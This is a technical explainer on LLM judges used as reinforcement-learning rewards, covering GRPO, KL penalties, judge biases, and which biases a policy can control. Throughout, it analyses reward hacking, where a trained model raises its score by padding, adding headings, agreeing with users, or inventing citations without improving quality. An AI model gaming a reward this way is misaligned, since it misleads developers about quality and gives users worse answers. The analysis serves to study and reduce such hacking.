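# Judge Biases a Language Model Can and Cannot Exploit When the Judge Supplies Its Training Reward

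## How an LLM judge becomes a training reward

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares pieces of text, usually another language model's answers. Developers turned to LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics only count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they are a poor guide to the quality of an essay or a piece of advice. A judge needs only a prompt with some instructions, the question and the answer. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang et al., 2024) describes how the method has spread well beyond evaluation, with developers now also using judges to produce the feedback from which other models learn.

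LLM judges make systematic errors, called biases. Many give higher scores to longer answers, to answers with headings and bullet points, to confident phrasing, or to whichever answer comes first in the prompt. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a usable test for bias, which is whether the average score changes when only the surface of an answer changes and its facts and logic stay the same. A bias distorts the result when a judge evaluates a finished model. If the judge's score is used to train the model, the model's answers can shift to fit the bias, provided that the bias responds to something the model chooses, like length, and not to something the surrounding software chooses, like the order of two answers.

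### The training loop

The model under training is the *policy*. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Reinforcement learning with a judge repeats one short cycle:

1. The training software picks a prompt and samples one or more responses from the policy.
2. It places each response in the judge's prompt, and the judge returns a verdict.
3. It turns the verdict into a number, the reward.
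4. An update adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with a high reward become more probable and responses with a low reward less probable.

This arrangement grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, a separate *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) replaced the people with an off-the-shelf LLM, at less than a tenth of the cost by their estimate. They then tried removing the reward model as well, because it learns from the initial policy's responses and training steadily moves the policy away from them. In this direct version, the LLM rates each new response during training, and its rating is the reward. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the model before reinforcement learning 74%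 of the time, so training on a judge's scores can clearly improve a policy. However, the judge's errors also go directly into the reward.

### What the judge's prompt contains

Li and colleagues sort judges by how many responses sit in the prompt: one (pointwise judging), two (pairwise) or more (listwise).

A pointwise prompt contains the instructions, the user's question and a single response, so there is no order of responses to choose. Often it also contains a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this rubric setting. The judge returns a score. Lee and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the LLM gave each, instead of using the single number it would have printed. For example, 60% on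 a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives 7.4. They then rescaled the average to lie between −1 and 1.

A pairwise prompt contains two responses and a question about which is better. Lee and colleagues' labelling prompts began with instructions, followed by optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and a closing phrase to elicit "1" or "2" from the LLM. The software assembles the prompt after the policy has finished writing, so the software sets the order of the responses.

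The reward also depends on which response the judge compares each sample with. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare each sampled response with the one the policy gives when it always picks the likeliest next word. They run every comparison in both orders and average the two verdicts, so the reward is 0, ½ or 1. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), the report on a small general-purpose model, describes a simpler binary reward that depends on whether the response beats a reference answer. The difference matters a little because, in the scheme of Xu and colleagues, the comparison response improves along with the policy and also picks up the policy's tendencies.

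A listwise prompt contains a whole group of responses. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, use this format for machine translation. The judge writes a comparison of all the candidate translations, ranks them, and gives each a score that agrees with the ranking. They found that judges scoring one translation at a time often gave the same top score to translations of quite different quality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked translations with an average accuracy of 56% when it saw one per prompt and 70% when it saw the whole group. The software again sets the order in which the responses appear in the prompt. Each response's score now also depends on the others in its group. Because a frontier model that reads whole groups is too slow and expensive to use inside a training loop, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller judge.

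### Group relative policy optimisation

The algorithm behind much of this work is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses from the policy (Shao and colleagues used 64). Each response gets a reward $r_i$. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar r$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

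$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the response's *advantage*, which is positive if the response scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below. The update makes every token (a word or word fragment) in a response more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one update. Earlier methods estimated the average score with a second model about as large as the policy. GRPO computes the average from the group itself, which saves the memory the second model would need.

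Under this formula, only score differences within a group affect training, so scoring every response two points too high has no effect. If every response in a group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group, a problem Yang and colleagues had when judging translations one at a time. Dividing by the spread also removes the scale of the rewards, so scores of 7, 7, 6 and 6 produce exactly the same advantages as scores of 6.1, 6.1, 6 and 6. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on, leaves out the division and so keeps small differences small.

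### The penalty for drifting

Another term in the objective holds the policy near its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts more weight on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. Training then maximises the expected reward minus the divergence times a constant:

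$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the policy that maximises this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model produces two responses equally often and one gets 0.1 more reward, then with $\beta$ at 0.04 the higher-reward response ends up about twelve times as probable as the other. With $\beta$ at 1, it ends up only about 1.1 times as probable. GRPO's rescaling means these figures are only a guide to a real run, but a strong penalty still limits how far training can follow any difference in reward.

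The penalty limits good and bad differences from the reference model alike, though. The $r$ in the formula is whatever score the judge returned, and the penalty doesn't account for whether a response earned an extra tenth of a point by being better or by being longer. The limit can also loosen over time. In the iterative version of GRPO that Shao and colleagues describe, the reference model is reset to the current policy at the start of each iteration, so the total drift from the original model can keep growing.

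### True reward, bias and noise

The score that the judge returns is a *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, the quality that the score is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues write the relation between them as a sum:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $J$ the judge's score, $B$ the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\varepsilon$ random noise. The notation omits the rubric, which is also part of the judge's prompt. During training on open-ended tasks, nobody observes the true reward $r_{\mathrm{true}}$, so a rising score may come from better responses or from a rising $B$. Wang and colleagues use the term *reward hacking* only when the average of $B$ rises while the average true reward stays level or falls.

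Writing $B$ as a function of the response alone suits a pointwise judge. For a pairwise judge, $B$ must also cover the order of the two responses, which can change the verdict. Under the condition in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), a judge that gives answer P a 70% chance of being better when P comes first has position bias unless it gives answer Q a 30% chance when Q comes first. A *bias feature* can therefore be a property of the response or of how the software presents it, as long as it moves the score with no matching change in quality.

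In an evaluation, statistics can often correct for $B$. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, its measured accuracy will be 55% (90% of the correct half plus 20% of the wrong half). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to reverse this calculation by estimating the two rates on a calibration set of answers with known labels, which recovers the true 50% from the measured 55%. The correction is only as good as the calibration set, and it needs many more examples when the judge is close to guessing. But the accuracy being estimated stays fixed, because the model under evaluation does not change in response to its grade.

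The same correction does not carry over to a policy, which changes during training. The correction fixes an average over many answers, whereas GRPO uses each response's score relative to its group. The invented numbers below show the effect on four equally good responses when the judge adds one point for headings.

| Response | True reward | Bias | Judge's score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
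| With headings | 6 | 1 | 7 | +1 |
| With headings | 6 | 1 | 7 | +1 |
| Plain | 6 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| Plain | 6 | 0 | 6 | −1 |

An evaluator who averaged these scores would overstate the quality by half a point. In training, the policy would learn nothing from this group except to write more headings. The advantages would be the same if the bonus were a tenth of a point, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. Responses in real groups also differ in quality, and when those differences are large, a small bias has little effect on the advantages. The bias matters more as a policy's responses to a prompt become similar in quality, which tends to happen as training succeeds.

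Noise also pushes individual advantages up and down, but in no consistent direction, so over many groups the pushes largely cancel and the result is slower learning. The heading bonus does not cancel, because it pushes the same way every time. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) calls judge biases particularly concerning when the judge serves as a reward model, because the model under training may learn to exploit them instead of writing better responses.

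The judge's error rates also change during training, because the policy soon writes responses unlike those in the calibration set. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) makes this point about trained reward models, which must extrapolate further from their training data as the policy changes. It applies just as well to any correction fitted to a judge before training.

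### Methods for removing a judge's bias

Retraining the judge can reduce its biases, but most proposals take fewer resources because they leave its weights unchanged and instead change its prompt, its input or how its output is handled. These inference-time methods fall into eight groups.

- Swapping the order: judge each pair in both orders, then average the two verdicts or call a tie if they disagree.
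- Bias-aware prompts: name a bias in the judge's instructions and warn against it before the judge scores anything.
- Critique and bias detectors: have the judge, or a separate model, check a verdict for signs of bias, and then have the judge decide again.
- Score calibration: fit a correction on responses of known quality and apply it to later scores.
- Length penalties: subtract reward for length, or adjust the comparison to what it would be at equal length.
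- Input normalisation: convert every response to one plain format before it reaches the judge.
- References: put a trusted answer in the prompt for the judge to compare against.
- Juries: collect verdicts from several judges and average them or take a vote.

There is good evidence that some of these methods help in evaluation. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies, including order swapping, juries and references, and found significant gains in agreement with human preferences for some judges. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-critique improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, and that warnings in the prompt also helped in most cases. Both studies tested judges on fixed sets of responses. In training, each verdict affects the policy's later responses, which depend on whatever the debiased judge still rewards,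 so these studies don't show which methods still work after training.

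## What it means for a policy to control a bias

A policy can exploit a judge's bias only if something the policy does changes the feature that the judge reacts to. To state this exactly, write the judge's score as a function of three inputs:

$$s(x, y, z)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $z$ is everything the training software sets: the order of the responses, the wording of the template, the option labels (such as "A" and "B"), the choice of judge and the random seed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* divides the judge's input in nearly the same way, into an instruction, the responses and a "judgment context". Its definition of bias covers both length and answer order but does not specify where each one comes from.

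A feature of the response, such as its word count, is *policy-controllable* if its distribution for a given prompt changes when the policy changes. For example, training might raise a policy's average word count on a prompt from 150 to 300. A setting in $z$ is *policy-uncontrollable* if its distribution for a given prompt is the same for every policy. Software normally ensures this by choosing $z$ without reading the response, which makes $z$ independent of $y$ given $x$. The order of two responses is policy-uncontrollable if a coin flip decides it, and also if the policy's response always comes first, because a fixed order doesn't depend on the policy.

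Answer order is outside the policy's control only because of how the software sets it. If the software showed the longer response first, the policy could reach first place by writing more, and the judge's position bias would act as a second length bias. Similarly, if the software sent long responses to a cheaper judge, the policy could influence which judge scored its response by changing the length.

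In the pairwise judging scheme of Xu and colleagues, the comparison response comes from the policy. At any given point in training, it is independent of the policy's sample $y$. But it changes as training changes the policy, so it does not meet the definition of uncontrollable.

### Where the idea comes from

Reinforcement learning had a version of this distinction before anyone trained on LLM judges. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call part of an environment *exogenous* if the agent's actions never affect how it develops. Their example is a wireless network whose controller earns more reward when fewer users have low bandwidth. The number of customers and their behaviour also affect that reward, but the controller can't influence either. They proved that if the reward is the sum of an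 exogenous part and a part that depends on actions, then any policy optimal for the second part alone is optimal for the whole. The exogenous part only adds variation, which can slow learning.

This result applies when the bonus for first place is the same size for every response, but not when the bonus is larger for long responses, because the reward then no longer splits into two separate parts. The policy still cannot control the order, but the order affects how much reward it gets for writing at length.

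*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether an agent can have an incentive to control a variable. The test uses a causal diagram in which one node is the agent's decision, another is its reward, and arrows show what affects what. An incentive to control a variable can exist only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Control would be useful only if the variable affects the reward, and it is possible only if the decision affects the variable. A variable that isn't downstream of the decision has the same distribution under every policy.

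They illustrate this with a system that picks posts to maximise a user's clicks. The user's original opinions affect the clicks, so the system would get more clicks if it could change them, but they formed before it showed any posts. The posts can affect the user's later opinions, so the system can have an incentive to influence those. Being placed first in a biased judge's prompt is like the original opinions, because it would raise the score but the policy's response can't affect it. The policy can control length through its response, and length affects the score.

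The diagram shows which features a policy could gain from, but Everitt and colleagues note that it can't compare the strength of two incentives. For a judge, an incentive's strength depends partly on the *bias coefficient*, the proxy reward that one unit of the feature earns with quality held fixed.

### Control, quality and style

Whether a policy can control a property of its answers is separate from whether that property makes the answers better. A policy can control correctness too, since it can learn to get more sums right, which is why developers train it to do so. Together, these two distinctions give four cases.

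| | Affects quality | Doesn't affect quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy controls it | Correctness; following the user's instructions | Padding; headings nobody asked for; an invented citation |
| Policy doesn't control it | Difficulty of the prompt | Order of the responses; option labels; random seed |

The bottom-left cell is nearly empty because true reward depends only on the prompt and the response. Given the prompt, a setting in $z$ that is independent of the response is therefore also independent of quality. Only properties of the prompt itself can belong in that cell. Difficulty is one example, since hard questions get worse answers and deserve lower scores. It largely drops out of the advantages because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt.

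Reward hacking exploits the judge biases that the policy can influence (the top-right cell). A correction that removed everything the policy could influence would also remove the reward for real improvements in quality (the top-left cell), which are the reason for training.

Control also doesn't depend on whether a feature is a matter of style or of meaning. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built CALM, a framework that tests judges for twelve biases by changing one thing in the judge's prompt and checking whether the verdict changes. They also record whether each bias relates to the answers, to the answers' meaning or to the instructions. Position bias and verbosity bias get identical entries (answers yes, meaning no, instructions no), yet a policy can write a longer answer but can't choose where the judge's prompt places it. Agreeing with a mistaken user changes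 what a response claims, while bold headings change only how it looks, and a policy can learn to do either.

A feature can also be controllable but hard for training to find. If a judge gives high scores to an odd phrase that the policy never samples, training has nothing to reinforce. The phrase is still controllable, because the definition requires only that a different policy would produce it more or less often.

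### Gaming and improvement

When a policy changes a feature to suit the judge, the change may improve its answers or only raise its scores. Researchers have studied the same question in people who face automated decisions, under the name *strategic classification*.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will do well, but parents who learned of this could buy books that nobody reads. The paper models the situation as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). Contestant sees the classifier and may alter his input, at a cost, before Jury classifies him. Acceptance is worth two points more than rejection, so Contestant alters his input only if the cheapest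 alteration that gets him accepted costs less than 2. Jury wants verdicts that are correct for the *original* input, so in this game every alteration is something to defend against.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, allow alterations to change the truth as well. Suppose a software company screens applicants partly on their open-source contributions, and an applicant who knows this starts to contribute more. If contributing builds skill, she becomes a better engineer. If skill leads people to contribute and contributing teaches them nothing, she has a better application and the same ability. Miller and colleagues treat her response as an intervention in a causal model and define the improvement that a classifier $f$ brings about as

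$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after adapting to } f}] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

where $Y$ is the true quality. The classifier incentivises improvement if $I(f)$ is positive and gaming otherwise.

Miller and colleagues show that a classifier that relies on a mere symptom of quality can produce real improvement as well as gaming. In their example, a feature $X$ causes quality, quality causes another feature $Z$, and the classifier rewards only $Z$. The average improvement in quality is exactly $-C_{12}$, where $C_{12}$ is a number in their cost function that is negative when changing $X$ and $Z$ together takes less effort than changing $Z$ alone. If $C_{12}$ is −0.5, average quality rises by half a point even though the classifier doesn't use $X$.

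A policy can control the length of its answers, though extra words don't in themselves make an answer better. A judge that favours length will improve the answers for a while if the policy's easiest way to write more is to fill in missing steps of an argument, but not if it is to repeat itself.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) distinguishes improving actions, which change both the true attribute and the observable feature, from gaming actions, which change only the feature. It cites an earlier result that a classifier can encourage improvement only if some way of improving takes less effort than every way of gaming. It argues that a well-designed classifier can still encourage improvement over a long run when this condition fails. The condition looks hard to meet for a length bonus, since padding is probably among the easiest things for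 a language model to write.

The parallel with training is fairly close. The judge corresponds to the classifier, the true reward to $Y$, and the KL penalty to the cost.

The comparison between a policy and Contestant fails on intention. Contestant knows the classifier and works out his best reply to it. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) similarly describes gaming as people intentionally modifying their features to deceive a model. A policy doesn't need to know anything about the judge or aim to deceive it. If its high-scoring responses happen to have more headings, the update makes headings more common, even if nobody intended this, and the developers may not notice.

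Two other differences follow from how training works. Contestant moves directly to his best reply, whereas a policy changes in small steps, starting from responses it already produces. Jury cares about the input before it was altered, but users will read the trained policy's response, so the response it would have written before training doesn't matter. Gaming by a trained policy has to be defined by its outcome rather than its motive, which is how Wang and colleagues define reward hacking.

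### Sorting the published biases

CALM changes either a response or the judge's instructions, and JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, does much the same. The location of a test's cue is a good first guide to who controls it, and a better guide than the name of the bias. For example, to test for bias against social groups, CALM adds a line to the instructions about the identity of one of the assistants, while JudgeBiasBench starts the response with words like "I am a woman". The software writes CALM's cue, but a policy could write JudgeBiasBench's.

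A response can often include the same words that a test puts in the judge's instructions, which makes control hard to determine. CALM's bandwagon test adds a statement to the instructions that, for example, 90% of people prefer one assistant. A policy can't edit the instructions, but it can write that most experts agree with its answer. The judge may not react to that claim in a response as it does in the instructions, so the table marks such cases as doubtful.

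| Bias | Catalogue | Policy controls it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity, or length | Both | Yes | The response ends where the policy ends it |
| Sentiment | Both | Yes | Emotional tone lies in the wording |
| Authority | Both | Yes | The policy can write a citation, real or invented |
| Beauty (formatting) | JudgeBiasBench | Yes | Headings and bold type are part of the response |
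| Assertiveness | JudgeBiasBench | Yes | The policy can leave out its hedges |
| Concreteness | JudgeBiasBench | Yes | The policy can add figures and technical terms |
| Sycophancy | JudgeBiasBench | Yes | The user's opinion is in the prompt, but the agreement is in the response |
| Gender and race | JudgeBiasBench | Yes | The cue is in the response's opening words |
| Fallacy oversight | CALM | Yes, but doubtful as a bias | The policy writes the faulty reasoning that the judge misses |
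| Position | Both | No | The software sets the order without reading the responses |
| Chain of thought | CALM | No | The template tells the judge whether to reason step by step first |
| Diversity | CALM | Doubtful | The instructions state the identity, but a response could too |
| Compassion fade | CALM | Doubtful | The software shows the judge a famous model's name, but a response could mention one |
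| Bandwagon | Both | Doubtful | The claimed majority is in the judge's context, but a response could claim one |
| Distraction | CALM | Doubtful | The irrelevant note is in the instructions, but a response could include one |
| Refinement awareness | CALM | Doubtful | The software tells the judge that a text is a revision, but a response could say so itself |
| Superficial reflection | JudgeBiasBench | Doubtful | The test puts "wait, wait, wait" between two responses, but the second could open with it |
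| Self-enhancement | CALM | Doubtful | The software picks the judge, but the policy's style can move towards the judge's own |

JudgeBiasBench groups its twelve biases into four categories that line up fairly well with whether the policy controls the bias. The *superficial quality* and *diversity* biases depend on cues inside the response, which the policy controls. The only *presentation* bias is position, which the policy doesn't control. The two *context* biases are bandwagon and superficial reflection, and it's unclear whether the policy controls either.

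Fallacy oversight fits awkwardly because the judge makes the opposite mistake, leaving the score unchanged when bad reasoning lowers an answer's quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* calls this a judgment error, a failure of knowledge or reasoning, and leaves it out of the benchmark. Training on such a judge would neither reward bad reasoning in itself nor discourage it.

A policy can also control a bias against a feature, by leaving that feature out. Ye and colleagues found that judges tended to prefer answers without emotional language, and that some marked down answers that ran too long. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran nine of CALM's tests on newer judges, including eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional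 tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. A policy trained on such a judge could earn more reward by writing flatly, even when the user wanted warmth.

The size of a bias in a test doesn't show whether a policy can exploit it. JudgeBiasBench reports the share of a judge's correct verdicts that turn wrong once the test adds the cue. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share was 45.8% for position and 41.2% for length. These biases would be about equally worrying in an evaluation, but in training the policy can exploit only the length bias, by writing longer answers, because it doesn't control which answer the judge sees first. Some newer judges are also much less sensitive to order. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 LLM judges hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places, although all eight decision models did change theirs.

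Reward models that score one response at a time offer a check on the sorting of biases. Lukassen and colleagues point out that five of their nine tests can't apply to such models, because those tests change the order of the responses or refer to them by label. The other four test for verbosity, authority, sentiment and fallacy oversight, whose cues are all in text that a policy writes. JudgeBiasBench likewise has no results for these models on position, bandwagon and superficial reflection. Scoring one response at a time therefore removes order from the reward and leaves the biases that a policy can act on.

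Self-enhancement is perhaps the hardest bias to classify. Ye and colleagues had each model score its own answers and those of other models without saying who wrote them. Qwen2 gave its own answers 7.64 on average, while the other judges gave the same answers 6.58. ChatGPT gave its own answers 5.21, lower than the 5.72 they received from the other judges. Since the judges saw no names, any favouritism must have come from the text. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists a related bias towards answers from models in the judge's own family. Developers choose both the judge and the model they train, but training can change the traits in the text that the judge responds to, so a policy from a different family could come to write more like the judge.

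## What training does with a bias towards answer order

If the software orders the responses regardless of their content, the model can't learn to exploit a judge's bias towards the first one. The bias can still slow learning considerably, and the remedies differ mainly in how much of that slowdown they remove.

### Why there is nothing to climb

Suppose a judge's score has one part for the response and one part for the order:

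$$r = q(x,y) + b\,z$$

The term $q$ depends on the prompt and the response. The software's settings $z$ now stand for the order alone, with $z = +1$ when the policy's response comes first and $z = -1$ when it comes second. The constant $b$ is the size of the bias, so the same response earns $2b$ more in first place than in second.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy's weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. That direction, the policy gradient, is

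$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the change to the weights that makes response $y$ more probable. In effect, training pushes towards each sampled response in proportion to its reward. With the score above, the gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] + b\,\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The order term splits into a product of averages because $z$ is independent of $y$. The last factor is zero for every policy because probabilities sum to one. A policy can't make one response more probable without making others less probable, so the pushes cancel on average. For example, if a policy writes one response 30% of the time and another 70%, and a single weight sets the odds between them, the push on that weight is 0.7 for the first response and −0.3 for the second. The average push is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

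This works even if the order isn't fair, as long as it is independent of the response. If the policy's response always comes first, $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is 1, but the other factor is still zero. If the order depended on the response's length, the expectation would no longer split into these two factors, and the order term would become $b\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[z]$, the direction that raises the policy's chance of being shown first.

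The bias doesn't change the policy that training ends up with, either. In the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, the order contributes the same factor, $e^{b\,\mathbb{E}[z]/\beta}$, to every response, and this factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized. This agrees with Dietterich and colleagues' result on exogenous rewards.

### What the bias costs in noise

The order term is zero only on average. In any one group, some responses happen to be shown in a favorable order and others don't, and GRPO reinforces higher-scoring responses whether their scores come from the order or from quality.

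Suppose the quality of the responses in a group has a standard deviation of 1, and $b$ is also 1. If the software flips a coin to set the order for each response, the order adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1. The variances add, so the standard deviation of the scores rises from 1 to $\sqrt{1+1}$, or about 1.41. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so a response one point better than the group's average gets an advantage of about 0.71 on average instead of 1, and the coin flip moves it above or below that.

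The bias does more harm as the responses become more alike. If the quality spread shrinks to 0.25 late in training, the total spread is about 1.03. GRPO then scales the quality differences to a spread of about 0.24, when without the bias it would have scaled them to 1. Most of the variation the policy learns from then comes from the random order of the answers.

GRPO's division also complicates the proof, because the spread it divides by depends on the coin flips. The conclusion still holds. A response's average advantage depends only on the values of $q$ in its group, and a response with a higher $q$ than another still gets a higher advantage on average. This is because its lead when the coin flips favour it is always larger than its deficit when they go against it.

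If the bonus is purely additive, using the same order for every response in a group avoids the noise without extra computation. Each response then gets the same $bz$, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

### When the bonus does not simply add

Pairwise judges rarely behave so neatly, because a verdict has a ceiling. A response that would win anyway gains little from first place, while one in a close contest gains a lot. A common way to model this is to write the probability that the policy's response wins as

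$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d + b\,z), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $d$ is how much better the judge rates the policy's response than the comparison response, leaving order aside. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. The table gives the probabilities for a strong order bias, $b = 2$.

| Judge's gap $d$ | No order bias | Policy's response first | Policy's response second | Average of both orders |
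| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Every column rises with $d$, so the average of both orders ranks responses exactly as an unbiased judge would, and the policy can still increase its reward only by raising $d$. However, at $d = 0$ the slope of the unbiased curve is 0.25, while the slope of the average is $\sigma(2)\times(1-\sigma(2))$, or about 0.105. A slightly better response therefore earns less than half as much extra reward as it would from an unbiased judge.

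The slope matters less if the reward is the probability itself, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which stretches small differences back out. It matters more if the judge prints a verdict and the reward is 0 or 1, because the randomness in each verdict doesn't shrink with the slope.

The flattening also applies to anything that raises $d$, which reflects how highly the judge rates the response, not its true quality. If the judge favors long answers, length raises $d$. An order bias shrinks the reward for extra length and for better quality by the same proportion, so the trade-off between them stays the same.

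### Counting conflicting verdicts as a tie

Xu and colleagues train their policies with a reward that counts conflicting verdicts as a tie, since one win and one loss average to ½.

To see what the rule does, take a judge with no randomness, which picks the policy's response whenever $d + bz$ is above zero. In first place the response wins if $d$ is above $-b$, and in second place only if $d$ is above $b$. The reward has three levels:

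- 1 if $d$ is above $b$
- ½ if $d$ lies between $-b$ and $b$
- 0 if $d$ is below $-b$

Inside the middle band, the tie zone, differences in quality don't change the reward. With $b = 2$, a response that the judge rates 0.1 better than the comparison and one it rates 1.9 better both get ½. If every response in a group falls in the zone, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Anything that raises $d$ can lift a response out of the zone. Suppose four responses have gaps of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.1. Their rewards are ½, ½, ½ and 1, and GRPO gives them advantages of about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. If 0.6 of the last response's gap came from padding, the update strongly reinforces a response that would otherwise have had a gap of 1.5 and tied with the rest, in which case the update would have favored none of them. The tie rule treats both answer orders equally, but it leaves a length bias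 in place and can let a little extra length determine which response is reinforced.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a harsher rule for repeated votes in creative writing. A response earns +1 only if it beats the comparison response in every vote, and −1 otherwise. The paper leaves open whether split votes should earn 0 instead. If a developer applied this rule to the two orders, a response would need a gap above $b$ to earn +1, and near-equal responses would earn −1.

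Xu and colleagues also trained policies by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses labelled better and worse. For DPO they kept only the pairs on which the verdicts agreed. This removes the noisiest labels, but it probably also tilts the training data towards pairs that differ greatly in something the judge likes, whether quality or length.

### Judging both orders, or one at random

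Swap-averaging, which judges the pair in both orders and averages the results, works because two responses have only two possible orders:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x,y,+1) + r(x,y,-1)\big]$$

Swap-averaging covers every value that $z$ can take, so the result doesn't depend on $z$. This holds exactly for each response, even if the bias isn't additive. It also involves no fitting to example data, so it holds equally well for responses the policy has not yet learned to write. The reward still depends on whatever the judge responds to in the text, including any order effect whose size varies with the content of the response.

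Randomizing the order takes one call to the judge instead of two. The average reward over many coin flips equals $\bar r$, so the policy has the same incentives, but each individual reward still depends on the flip.

Using each order once gives a less noisy reward than picking the order at random for each call, even with the same number of calls. Suppose a judge with $b = 2$ samples its verdicts and compares two equally good responses twice. The average of the two verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.35 if the software flips a coin for the order of each call, and 0.23 if it uses each order once. The slope is the same either way. With random order, it would take nearly five calls to reach the lower standard deviation.

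An exact average is harder to get with longer lists. A listwise judge could see four responses in 24 orders, and eight responses in 40,320. The software can then only average over a sample of orders, which brings back some of the noise.

### Splitting a score into content and order

Judging both orders also allows a direct measurement of the bias. Suppose the judge returns a score $s$ that is positive when it prefers the response it saw first. For two responses $c$ and $r$, the score splits into two parts:

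$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(c,r) - s(r,c)\big], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(c,r) + s(r,c)\big]$$

If the judge favours $c$ over $r$ by 2.5 when $c$ comes first, and $r$ over $c$ by 0.5 when $r$ comes first, it has picked the first response both times. The content part is 1 in favour of $c$, and the order part is 1.5 in favour of whichever response comes first.

These proportions are realistic for at least one evaluator. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested a small network that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts which of two replies a person preferred. On average, the order part of its scores was 1.5 times as large as the content part. The network was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred reply always came first, and 19.2% of the time when it came second. An earlier version of the paper reported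 the network's accuracy as about 95%. The corrected figure, which uses only the content part, is 64.7%.

In 75.8% of the 8,552 test pairs, the network preferred the first reply in both orders. Under the tie rule, those pairs would get a reward of ½. On the remaining quarter, Kirin's figures imply that the network was right about four times in five. Averaging the scores from the two orders instead of the verdicts also keeps some information from the pairs with conflicting verdicts, so a pipeline that can read a judge's scores or probabilities should average those.

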